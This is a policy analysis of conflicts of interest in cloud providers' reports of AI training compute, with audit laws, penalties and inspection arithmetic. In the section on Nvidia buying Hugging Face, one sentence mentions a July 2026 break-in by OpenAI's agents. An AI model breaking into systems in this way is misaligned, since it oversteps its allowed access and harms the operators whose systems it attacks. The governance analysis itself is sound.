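Unlike Microsoft, which would survive losing OpenAI, a smaller provider might fail if it lost its main customer. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in renting out Nvidia chips, reported in its 2025 share prospectus that 62 per cent of its revenue the year before came from Microsoft. A provider that depends this much on one customer, and may have borrowed heavily to buy chips for it, has a stronger motive to lie. It also has less to fear if someone exposes a false report, because it has few other customers to lose.

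### Checking itself or a rival

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop their own AI models. When Google trains a Gemini model in its own data centres, its cloud staff would have to report on colleagues in another part of the company. They would have no outside customer to lose, but Google would bear all the consequences of an honest report, including any fine or delay.

A cloud provider that checks a rival's disclosures could learn the rival's secrets. FTC staff found that cloud companies could obtain developers' models and development methods, confidential chip design plans, and figures on customers' use and revenue. One cloud company wrote in an internal document that a partnership would help it learn the "art" of refining models more quickly. Another described the information it received as a "multi-year crystal ball" on what computing equipment AI would need.

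A duty to check compute would increase this flow of information. The European guidelines allow failed experiments to be left out, but a provider that left them out would have to learn which ones had failed. That is some of the most useful information a rival could have, because the rival could avoid repeating them. Anthropic already warns investors that the cloud companies have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms". It has also agreed to buy up to $120.5 billion of computing power from SpaceXAI, which makes the competing Grok models.

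A cloud company that competes with its customer may also report too much. If it is about to release its own model, and a report of suspicious activity would delay the customer's model by three months, it might flag a pattern that it would have ignored in its own work. Firms may also be overcautious without wanting to hurt a competitor. Chip sellers, for example, reportedly turned away lawful Chinese business under the new American export rule.

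Regulators would probably find a provider's false alarms easier to correct than its false reassurances, because a wrongly accused developer has every reason to object and can produce its own records, while a wrongly cleared one will say nothing. A false alarm could still harm the developer, which might have to reveal confidential plans to defend itself or miss its release date while the regulator investigated.

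Rivalry with a developer doesn't simply cancel the bias that comes from selling to it or owning its shares. Amazon would gain from a delay to Claude if business customers bought its own Nova models instead, but it would also lose through its stake in Anthropic and its sales of Claude. A regulator could not know in advance which interest would prevail, or whether the same one would prevail in the next report.

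A company that offers its own models alongside competitors' in a catalogue has a conflict of interest when it decides which incidents to report. FTC staff asked how cloud companies might steer customers towards their own models and away from other developers' models. A catalogue operator could do so by reporting every fault in a competitor's model while treating faults in its own as minor. Apple and Google have a similar conflict as app store operators, because they distribute other companies' chatbots and take a commission on many of the subscriptions, but also offer their own AI assistants.

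### A model host owned by a chip maker

Nvidia confirmed in September 2026 that it was buying Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion and promised to keep the service open, The Next Web reported. The purchase creates a conflict of interest even if Nvidia doesn't influence Hugging Face's decisions. Nvidia sells chips to cloud companies and AI developers, and Hugging Face stores many of the models that run on those chips. Nvidia also publishes models on Hugging Face.

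If an attack like the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents happened while Nvidia owned Hugging Face, Hugging Face might have to give the police or a regulator evidence against one of the most important users of Nvidia's chips. Staff who expected Nvidia to object might wait until they were more certain before making the attack public, even if nobody at Nvidia had asked them to.

Nvidia also bought shares in Anthropic during the November sale, and it has invested in CoreWeave, which used the money to buy more of its chips, according to Lee. A regulator might compare an attestation from an Nvidia chip with billing records from CoreWeave and file hashes from Hugging Face, and think it had three independent pieces of evidence. But Nvidia would have made the chip, invested in CoreWeave and owned Hugging Face. The records could still be accurate, but their agreement would be weaker evidence than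 it appeared.

A host owned by a chip maker faces less direct pressure than one owned by a developer. Nvidia supplies many competing developers and would damage its business with the others if it used Hugging Face to favour one of them. But it would have a reason to play down any finding that might lead governments to restrict large training runs, since every developer would then need fewer chips.

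### Would a provider and a developer collude?

Heim and colleagues warn that a cloud provider and an AI developer that are the same company or close partners have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", because both profit from rapid progress in AI. They give Microsoft's ties with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic as examples. They wrote in 2024, before those companies had made many of their largest commitments.

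The warning is based on cloud providers' incentives. Neither Heim and colleagues nor the FTC's account of the partnerships documents a case in which a provider misreported a customer's AI use. But this is weak evidence that they are honest, because providers have rarely had to make such reports.

A provider would find it difficult to falsify its bills outright. It uses the same billing system to charge customers and to calculate the revenue in its financial accounts, which outside auditors check. The developer records the same payments as a cost. If Amazon deleted half of Anthropic's chip-hours from its bills, Amazon's revenue would no longer match Anthropic's spending, and both companies now have public shareholders who could sue. The companies also want to impress investors with large sales and computing capacity, which discourages them from understating either in their accounts.

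A provider's accounts guard against a false report to the regulator only if someone compares the two. A provider could keep accurate accounts and send the regulator a false extract from them. Its published accounts would not reveal this, because they give totals in dollars and do not show how many chips a customer used. Minimum payments, like those Anthropic owes Amazon, make the comparison harder because they may not match the computing the customer used.

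The safeguard of having a sale recorded in two companies' books is weakest when a company checks itself. Google's AI researchers may have an internal computing budget, but Alphabet removes payments between its own divisions when it prepares its group accounts. Its auditors check its costs, but there is no outside customer whose books should show the same amount.

A provider can also collude without falsifying a bill. Suppose a customer rents 40,000 H100s for 60 days for a single training run with 16-bit numbers. If the provider assumes 45 per cent utilisation, it estimates 9.2 × 10^25 operations, just below the American threshold of 10^26. If it assumes 50 per cent, it estimates about 1.03 × 10^26, just above the threshold. Both assumptions are within the usual range, so a provider that chose 45 per cent to please its customer could defend the choice if questioned. The chance of being caught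 in a lie would be close to zero, so even the threat of a $1.2 billion loss would do little to change its behaviour.

The provider could also choose not to look, for example by leaving the chip counters unread or never asking what the customer did with 45 unexplained days. Neither company would have to propose anything improper, and there would be no email or altered invoice for an investigator to find.

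## Which arrangements would make an intermediary's report trustworthy?

A cloud provider's report would be easiest to trust if the provider supplied only raw records, such as chip-hours, and left the checking to someone the developer did not choose or pay. The audit laws that American states passed in 2026 require much less than this. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, but developers can choose and pay their auditors, and the audits do not cover the total amount of computing used.

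Most proposed remedies come from industries where the client pays for the check itself, and some of them would do little to make cloud providers' reports more trustworthy.

### Who pays and who chooses

Under a levy, every large developer would pay into a fund, and a regulator would pay the checkers from it, much as the researchers in Gujarat did. An outside auditor would no longer fear losing its fee after an unwelcome report. But no fund could replace Amazon's income from Anthropic, which comes from renting out chips.

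Raising the money would be fairly easy. A 0.1 per cent levy on Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending in the first half of 2026 would have raised about $9 million. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that even the most thorough audits of a developer would cost several million dollars a year.

Other proposed payers include insurers, which lose money if they misjudge a risk and so have good reason to want accurate audits. This argument is stronger for safety practices than for compute, because whether a model took 9 × 10^24 operations or 1.1 × 10^25 to train makes little difference to the claims an insurer may have to pay. A public fund could be biased if the government running it wanted the country's AI companies to look good.

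Brundage and colleagues decline to recommend any one payment model because there is little evidence on how the alternatives perform. Their caution seems right, since even the Gujarat experiment did not isolate the effect of payment.

If a regulator assigned the auditor, the developer could not choose a lenient one. The assigned auditor might know little about the developer's technology, but could hire specialists. A regulator cannot assign a cloud provider in the same way, because only the company that rented out the chips has the records, but the regulator can assign someone to examine them.

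An auditor with a guaranteed fee may still depend on the developer for access. Developers take part in outside evaluations voluntarily, so an evaluator that wants to test the next model has to stay on good terms with its developer. Brundage and colleagues point out that this pressures evaluators to soften their findings. Unlike a levy, a legal right of access would remove that pressure, because the developer could no longer punish an honest evaluator by shutting it out.

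### Back-checks and penalties

Back-checks and penalties discourage a cloud provider from lying, whether it wants to keep a customer, protect its shares or hurt a rival. Back-checks make a false report more likely to be caught, and penalties increase what the provider loses if it is caught.

Back-checks are harder to arrange for computing than for pollution. An inspector can measure a factory chimney's emissions again a week later, but not a training run after it has ended. The provider would therefore have to keep hourly records of which chips each customer used, and publish a hash of those records each day. Inspectors could also visit during a large rental. Such visits cost money and disturb the data centre, and an inspector may grow friendly with the staff over the years.

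The penalty for a false report would have to be very large. In the earlier example, it had to exceed $1.2 billion to outweigh the developer's contract alone, and $21.2 billion if the provider also owned a $100 billion stake in the developer.

The European Union's AI Act, which allows fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover on developers, gives an idea of what is possible. Judging by its latest quarter, Microsoft's yearly revenue is roughly $360 billion, and 3 per cent of that is about $11 billion. A fine of that size would be enough to outweigh the contract alone, but only about half of what the contract and the stake together require. If back-checks raised the chance of discovery from 5 to 20 per cent, however, the necessary loss would fall to:

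($60 million + $1 billion) ÷ 0.20 = $5.3 billion

The fine would then be more than enough. Neither remedy would do the job alone in this example.

Heavy penalties could also lead to over-reporting, because a provider that feared an $11 billion fine might report every large job as suspicious and leave the regulator to sort through the reports. Penalties also wouldn't deter a provider from picking a convenient but defensible assumption, such as 45 per cent utilisation instead of 50. The law could avoid this by setting the utilisation rate itself and requiring the provider to report facts that are plainly true or false, such as that a job used 28.8 million chip-hours.

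### Disclosure, separation and licensing

Disclosing financial ties is easy, but it doesn't remove any conflicts of interest. It helps a regulator decide how far to trust a report and which providers' reports to double-check first. Disclosure is less useful when nearly all the candidates have ties. If a regulator learned that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all own shares in Anthropic, it would still need records from whichever of them had rented Anthropic the chips.

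A government could go further and make the large cloud companies split off their AI model businesses. The cloud business would then no longer check developers within its own company or compete with its customers. But it would still depend on developers for income, and it would keep its shares in them unless the government also ordered it to sell those. Breaking up some of the world's largest companies would also be very expensive if the only aim were to get honest chip-hour reports.

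A cheaper arrangement would separate people instead of companies. Brundage and colleagues describe the "clean teams" that companies use when they negotiate a merger. Members of these teams see the other side's confidential information but take no part in decisions where it could give their employer an advantage. A cloud provider could put a similar team in charge of its reports and forbid it to talk to the staff who build the provider's own models. This would protect a rival's secrets but be less effective against bias, because the provider would still gain or lose from what the team reported.

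Licensing would let a regulator inspect providers' meters, set rules for how they measure usage, and threaten to withdraw a licence. However, a government is unlikely to shut down a cloud that its hospitals and banks rely on, and the provider knows this. The threat would be more believable if the licence covered only very large AI rentals, because the regulator could suspend it without cutting off other customers. The requirement would also have to cover developers' own data centres, or some developers would have a new reason to stop renting. Smaller cloud companies would find a licence harder to afford than Amazon would, which could leave developers with fewer providers to choose from.

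Someone would also need to check the outside auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies. The non-profit could withdraw a poor auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards.

### Employees who know what happened

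A provider that decides not to read its chip counters creates no false invoice, but employees who heard the decision may be willing to report it. Protecting these employees takes few resources, although some reports will be mistaken or malicious. Employees can also report only what they know, and a technician who sees 20,000 busy chips may not know which model they are training.

The current protections mostly cover employees of AI developers. SB 53, as passed by the California Legislature, requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers. If the company retaliates, those employees can sue it and recover their legal fees, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The Illinois act also creates confidential reporting channels and protects employees who raise concerns about AI safety, the news site StateScoop reports.

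The Illinois General Assembly defined a "covered employee" as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That definition does not clearly cover a billing clerk at a cloud company who notices that someone has shortened a usage record. If governments relied on cloud records, they would need to extend the protection to people like that clerk. In the most demanding audits, Brundage and colleagues would also reward people who disclose computing power that a developer has not accounted for.

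### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues set out four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how far others should trust an audit:

| Level | Length of the audit | Rough cost | Can it detect undisclosed training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | No |
| 2. Moderate | Months | $1 million or more | No |
| 3. High | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Major runs, if the compute records are good enough |
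| 4. Very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Yes, including fairly small runs |

At level 1, the auditor tests a single AI system and largely accepts what the company says about everything else. At level 2, the auditor also reads internal documents and compute allocation records, interviews staff, repeats some of the company's own tests, and checks that the model it examined is the one customers are using. The auditor still assumes the company is not actively deceiving it.

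At level 3, auditors have access to everything, have the authority to examine any decision or system, and monitor the company continuously. Level 4 adds several independently selected teams, inspections at short notice, attestation by the chips, and destructive testing of some hardware to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues think that level 4 might be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

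They recommend level 1 as the minimum for advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. An auditor at either level could miss the omission that matters most here, a large training run that the developer never mentioned. In January 2026 they thought level 3 might be ready by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, but only if large investments began soon, and they called both dates uncertain.

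Cloud records could help close this gap before the higher levels are ready. If every provider sent a level 2 auditor a monthly total of the chip-hours a developer had rented, the auditor could compare the sum with the developer's own allocation records and ask about any difference.

The paper recommends no general payment model, but at level 3 it requires that an audit's funding come from someone other than the audited company. Its level 2 requirements are weaker, and include that auditors disclose the terms of their engagement and earn their income from more than one source. Several of its co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and could gain from wider auditing. That is a reason for some caution about its case for more audits, though the paper openly describes what the cheaper ones would miss.

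The paper also warns of what it calls an abstraction error, in which an auditor is right about the part it examined but wrong about the company as a whole. An auditor might find a developer's best-known product well protected and never see a riskier internal version. A cloud provider that hosted only part of a training run could mislead a regulator in the same way, even if it reported on that part correctly.

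### What the audit laws say about independence

Under the Illinois act, a large developer retains its own auditor and may pay it, according to the Illinois General Assembly. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the results. But an auditor that wanted to be hired again next year would still have a reason to please the client. The act is less strict than the governor's office made it sound when it said, in StateScoop's paraphrase, that auditors "without financial conflicts of interest" would conduct the state's audits.

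California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, but neither requires a developer to hire one. AB 1405 creates a public register, and from 2029 only registered auditors may check whether a company's AI controls comply with state law. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars auditors from having interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, but reasonable payment for the audit does not by itself count as one. SB 813 requires a state agency to draw up criteria by 2028 for "independent verification organizations", which would assess the risks of AI systems. These organizations may accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

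The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a commitment to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Google was the only one of the three largest American cloud companies to sign, alongside Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Each company promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides for no common auditor appointed by the government and no single testing method. The companies will work out standards among themselves.

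| | Is an audit compulsory? | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | What does independence mean? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, yearly from 2028 | The developer | The developer may | No financial interest on either side, and no fee tied to results |
| California AB 1405 | No | Not specified | The audited company may | No interest likely to impair judgement, and no auditing of one's own work |
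| California SB 813 | No | The company, if it wants an assessment | The assessed company may | No operational dependence or control, and no fee tied to results |
| White House accord | No, but the signatories promised one | The company | Not specified in the auditor clause | Not defined in the auditor clause |

All four would let a company choose and pay its own checker. They address the crudest conflicts of interest, such as a bonus for a favourable report, but not the checker's wish for repeat business.

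Legislators also removed some stronger provisions from the California bills. An earlier draft of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit. It still bars people from auditing work they had a material part in as employees during the previous 12 months.

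An early version of SB 813 would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a court would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. Fewer developers may now want an assessment, but those that do have less to gain from a lenient assessor.

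The same rules would keep many cloud providers from acting as auditors. Amazon owns shares in Anthropic, so it could not audit Anthropic under the Illinois act. AB 1405 would bar a provider from assessing a system that it had materially designed or operated for the developer, which might include a training cluster. It is less clear whether a provider without shares could be an auditor, because the Illinois act does not define "financial interest" and a very large rental contract might count as one. The rules do not stop a provider from supplying its records to an auditor, which is a more suitable role for it.

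The Illinois auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, which could include a developer's cloud bills. But the audit tests compliance with the act's rules on safety frameworks and transparency, and those rules don't require the auditor to recalculate the training total.

### Records from companies with different paymasters

A regulator can rely less on any one company's honesty by comparing records from several companies that make money in different ways. Chip sellers, electricity suppliers, satellite operators and a second cloud provider each have records relevant to a large training run.

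Chip sales records show how many chips a company could have. If a seller delivered 20,000 chips to a data centre whose owner reports only 12,000, the regulator knows it has to find the other 8,000. The records do not show how the chips were used, and they become less useful once owners resell or move the chips. The seller also has an incentive to keep its customers happy.

A data centre's electricity use is difficult to hide because the centre cannot run without power, and the supplier's meter measures how much it uses and when. The supplier needs the data centre's business, but it has no stake in whether a model stayed below a legal threshold. A company that generates its own power on site would have to report its fuel use as well.

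Satellite images can reveal a new building, its cooling equipment and its connection to the grid. A regulator can buy the images itself, so the developer has the least influence over this source. The images are also the least specific source, since they can't show who rented the chips inside the building.

A second cloud provider can report what the same developer did on the second provider's chips, which the regulator needs to work out the developer's total. It could also rerun a sample of the training intervals that ran on the first provider's chips, if the developer had saved the necessary records. This check is independent only if the second provider doesn't share the first one's interests. Google would be a poor choice to check Amazon's report on Anthropic, because both companies own shares in Anthropic and sell its models.

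Suppose three records each have a 50 per cent chance of failing to expose a false statement. If their errors are unrelated, all three will fail only one time in eight. If one company can influence all of them, all three may still fail one time in two. A regulator should therefore ask who owns, funds or supplies each source before counting it as separate evidence.

### One training run and five false statements

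Suppose a developer rents 20,000 H100s at a European data centre for 60 days, trains one model for 45 days and uses the chips to answer users' questions for the other 15. At 35 per cent utilisation, the training takes about 2.7 × 10^25 operations, well above the European threshold of 10^25. The developer would prefer to declare 9 × 10^24, the amount that 15 days of training would take.

The regulator has the provider's bill and the electricity supplier's meter readings. It also sends inspectors unannounced on three of the 60 days, chosen at random. On each visit, they measure what the chips are doing and ask the developer to show them the job.

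| False statement | Cloud's bill | Electricity meter | Three random visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer says it rented the chips for 15 days | Exposes it | Exposes it if the cluster has its own meter | Almost certain to expose it |
| The provider supports that claim with a shortened bill | Does not expose it | Exposes it if the cluster has its own meter | Almost certain to expose it |
| The developer admits to 60 days but says only 15 were training | Does not expose it | May raise suspicion | 88% chance |
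| The developer says it trained three smaller models | Does not expose it | Does not expose it | Only if inspectors compare saved weights |
| The developer hides further training at another cloud | Does not expose it | Does not expose it | Unlikely to expose it |

Meter readings reveal a shortened bill because the chips use so much power. At about 10 kilowatts for each server of eight H100s, the cluster draws 25 megawatts before cooling, or 9,000 megawatt-hours in 15 days and 36,000 in 60. On a campus that used 500 megawatts, however, the cluster would be only 5 per cent of the total, and ordinary changes in other customers' use could hide it. The provider might also say that another customer had the chips for the missing 45 days. The regulator could then ask for that customer's name and look for a matching payment.

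If the developer admits to renting the chips for 60 days but lies about what they did, the bill and the total on the meter are both accurate and fit the false account as well as the true one. Detailed power readings might show the rhythm of training, but other work can produce the same pattern. The visits are much more useful here. The developer has given a false description of 30 of the 60 days, so the chance that three visits all miss those days is:

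30/60 × 29/59 × 28/58 ≈ 12 per cent

Three visits have an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one. If inspectors had time to visit only one large rental in five, the overall chance of discovery would be about 18 per cent, close to the 20 per cent used in the penalty calculation. Inspectors would still have to rule out failed experiments, which the developer does not have to count.

The claim to have trained three separate models is harder to disprove, since the chips were training on all 45 days. Inspectors would need copies, or at least hashes, of the weights from different days, and the developer's help in showing whether training continued from the earlier weights to the later ones. To check for training at another cloud, the regulator has to go to the second provider, which it can do only if it knows the developer used one.

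### Cost, expertise and secrets

Audit fees are small for the largest developers. A $1 million audit is about 0.01 per cent of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in half a year. Illinois requires an audit once a developer reaches $500 million in yearly revenue. At that level, a $1 million audit would take 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue, and one costing $5 million a year would take 1 per cent. Staff time and delayed releases could cost more than the fee. A regulator could limit the burden by collecting chip-hour figures from everyone and sending inspectors only where the records don't match or the random draw selects a site.

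A shortage of qualified people is a more serious problem. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on evaluating the safety of advanced AI at specialised organisations. METR has about 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has 15 to 20. The British government's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff. If a law suddenly required many thorough audits, inexperienced firms might meet the demand by approving whatever they were shown.

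Checking compute takes fewer of these specialists than testing a model for dangerous abilities. An accountant can compare bills with chip-hours, and an electrical engineer can read a meter. AB 1405 already lets licensed accountants do AI audits under their profession's rules on independence and reporting. The specialists would be needed for harder questions, such as whether a job was a failed experiment or part of the final model's training.

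Developers also worry that auditors will leak their secrets, particularly if the same auditor works for several rivals. The Illinois act lets a developer restrict copying and note-taking and make auditors read documents on its premises. Technology may reduce the risk further. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has worked with Anthropic and the British institute on a test that used protected environments on Nvidia H100s so that neither side had to reveal its secrets to the other. Brundage and colleagues report that this approach has so far involved only small systems that were not in commercial use.

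Developers can also use security rules to obstruct an audit. An auditor who may not copy a document will find it hard to prove later what it contained, and a developer could label almost anything a trade secret. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing a rule from financial auditing, under which an auditor who is refused evidence without good reason reports the refusal and draws an unfavourable conclusion. Under that rule, a developer that declined without good reason to explain 45 days of rented chips would get a worse report.
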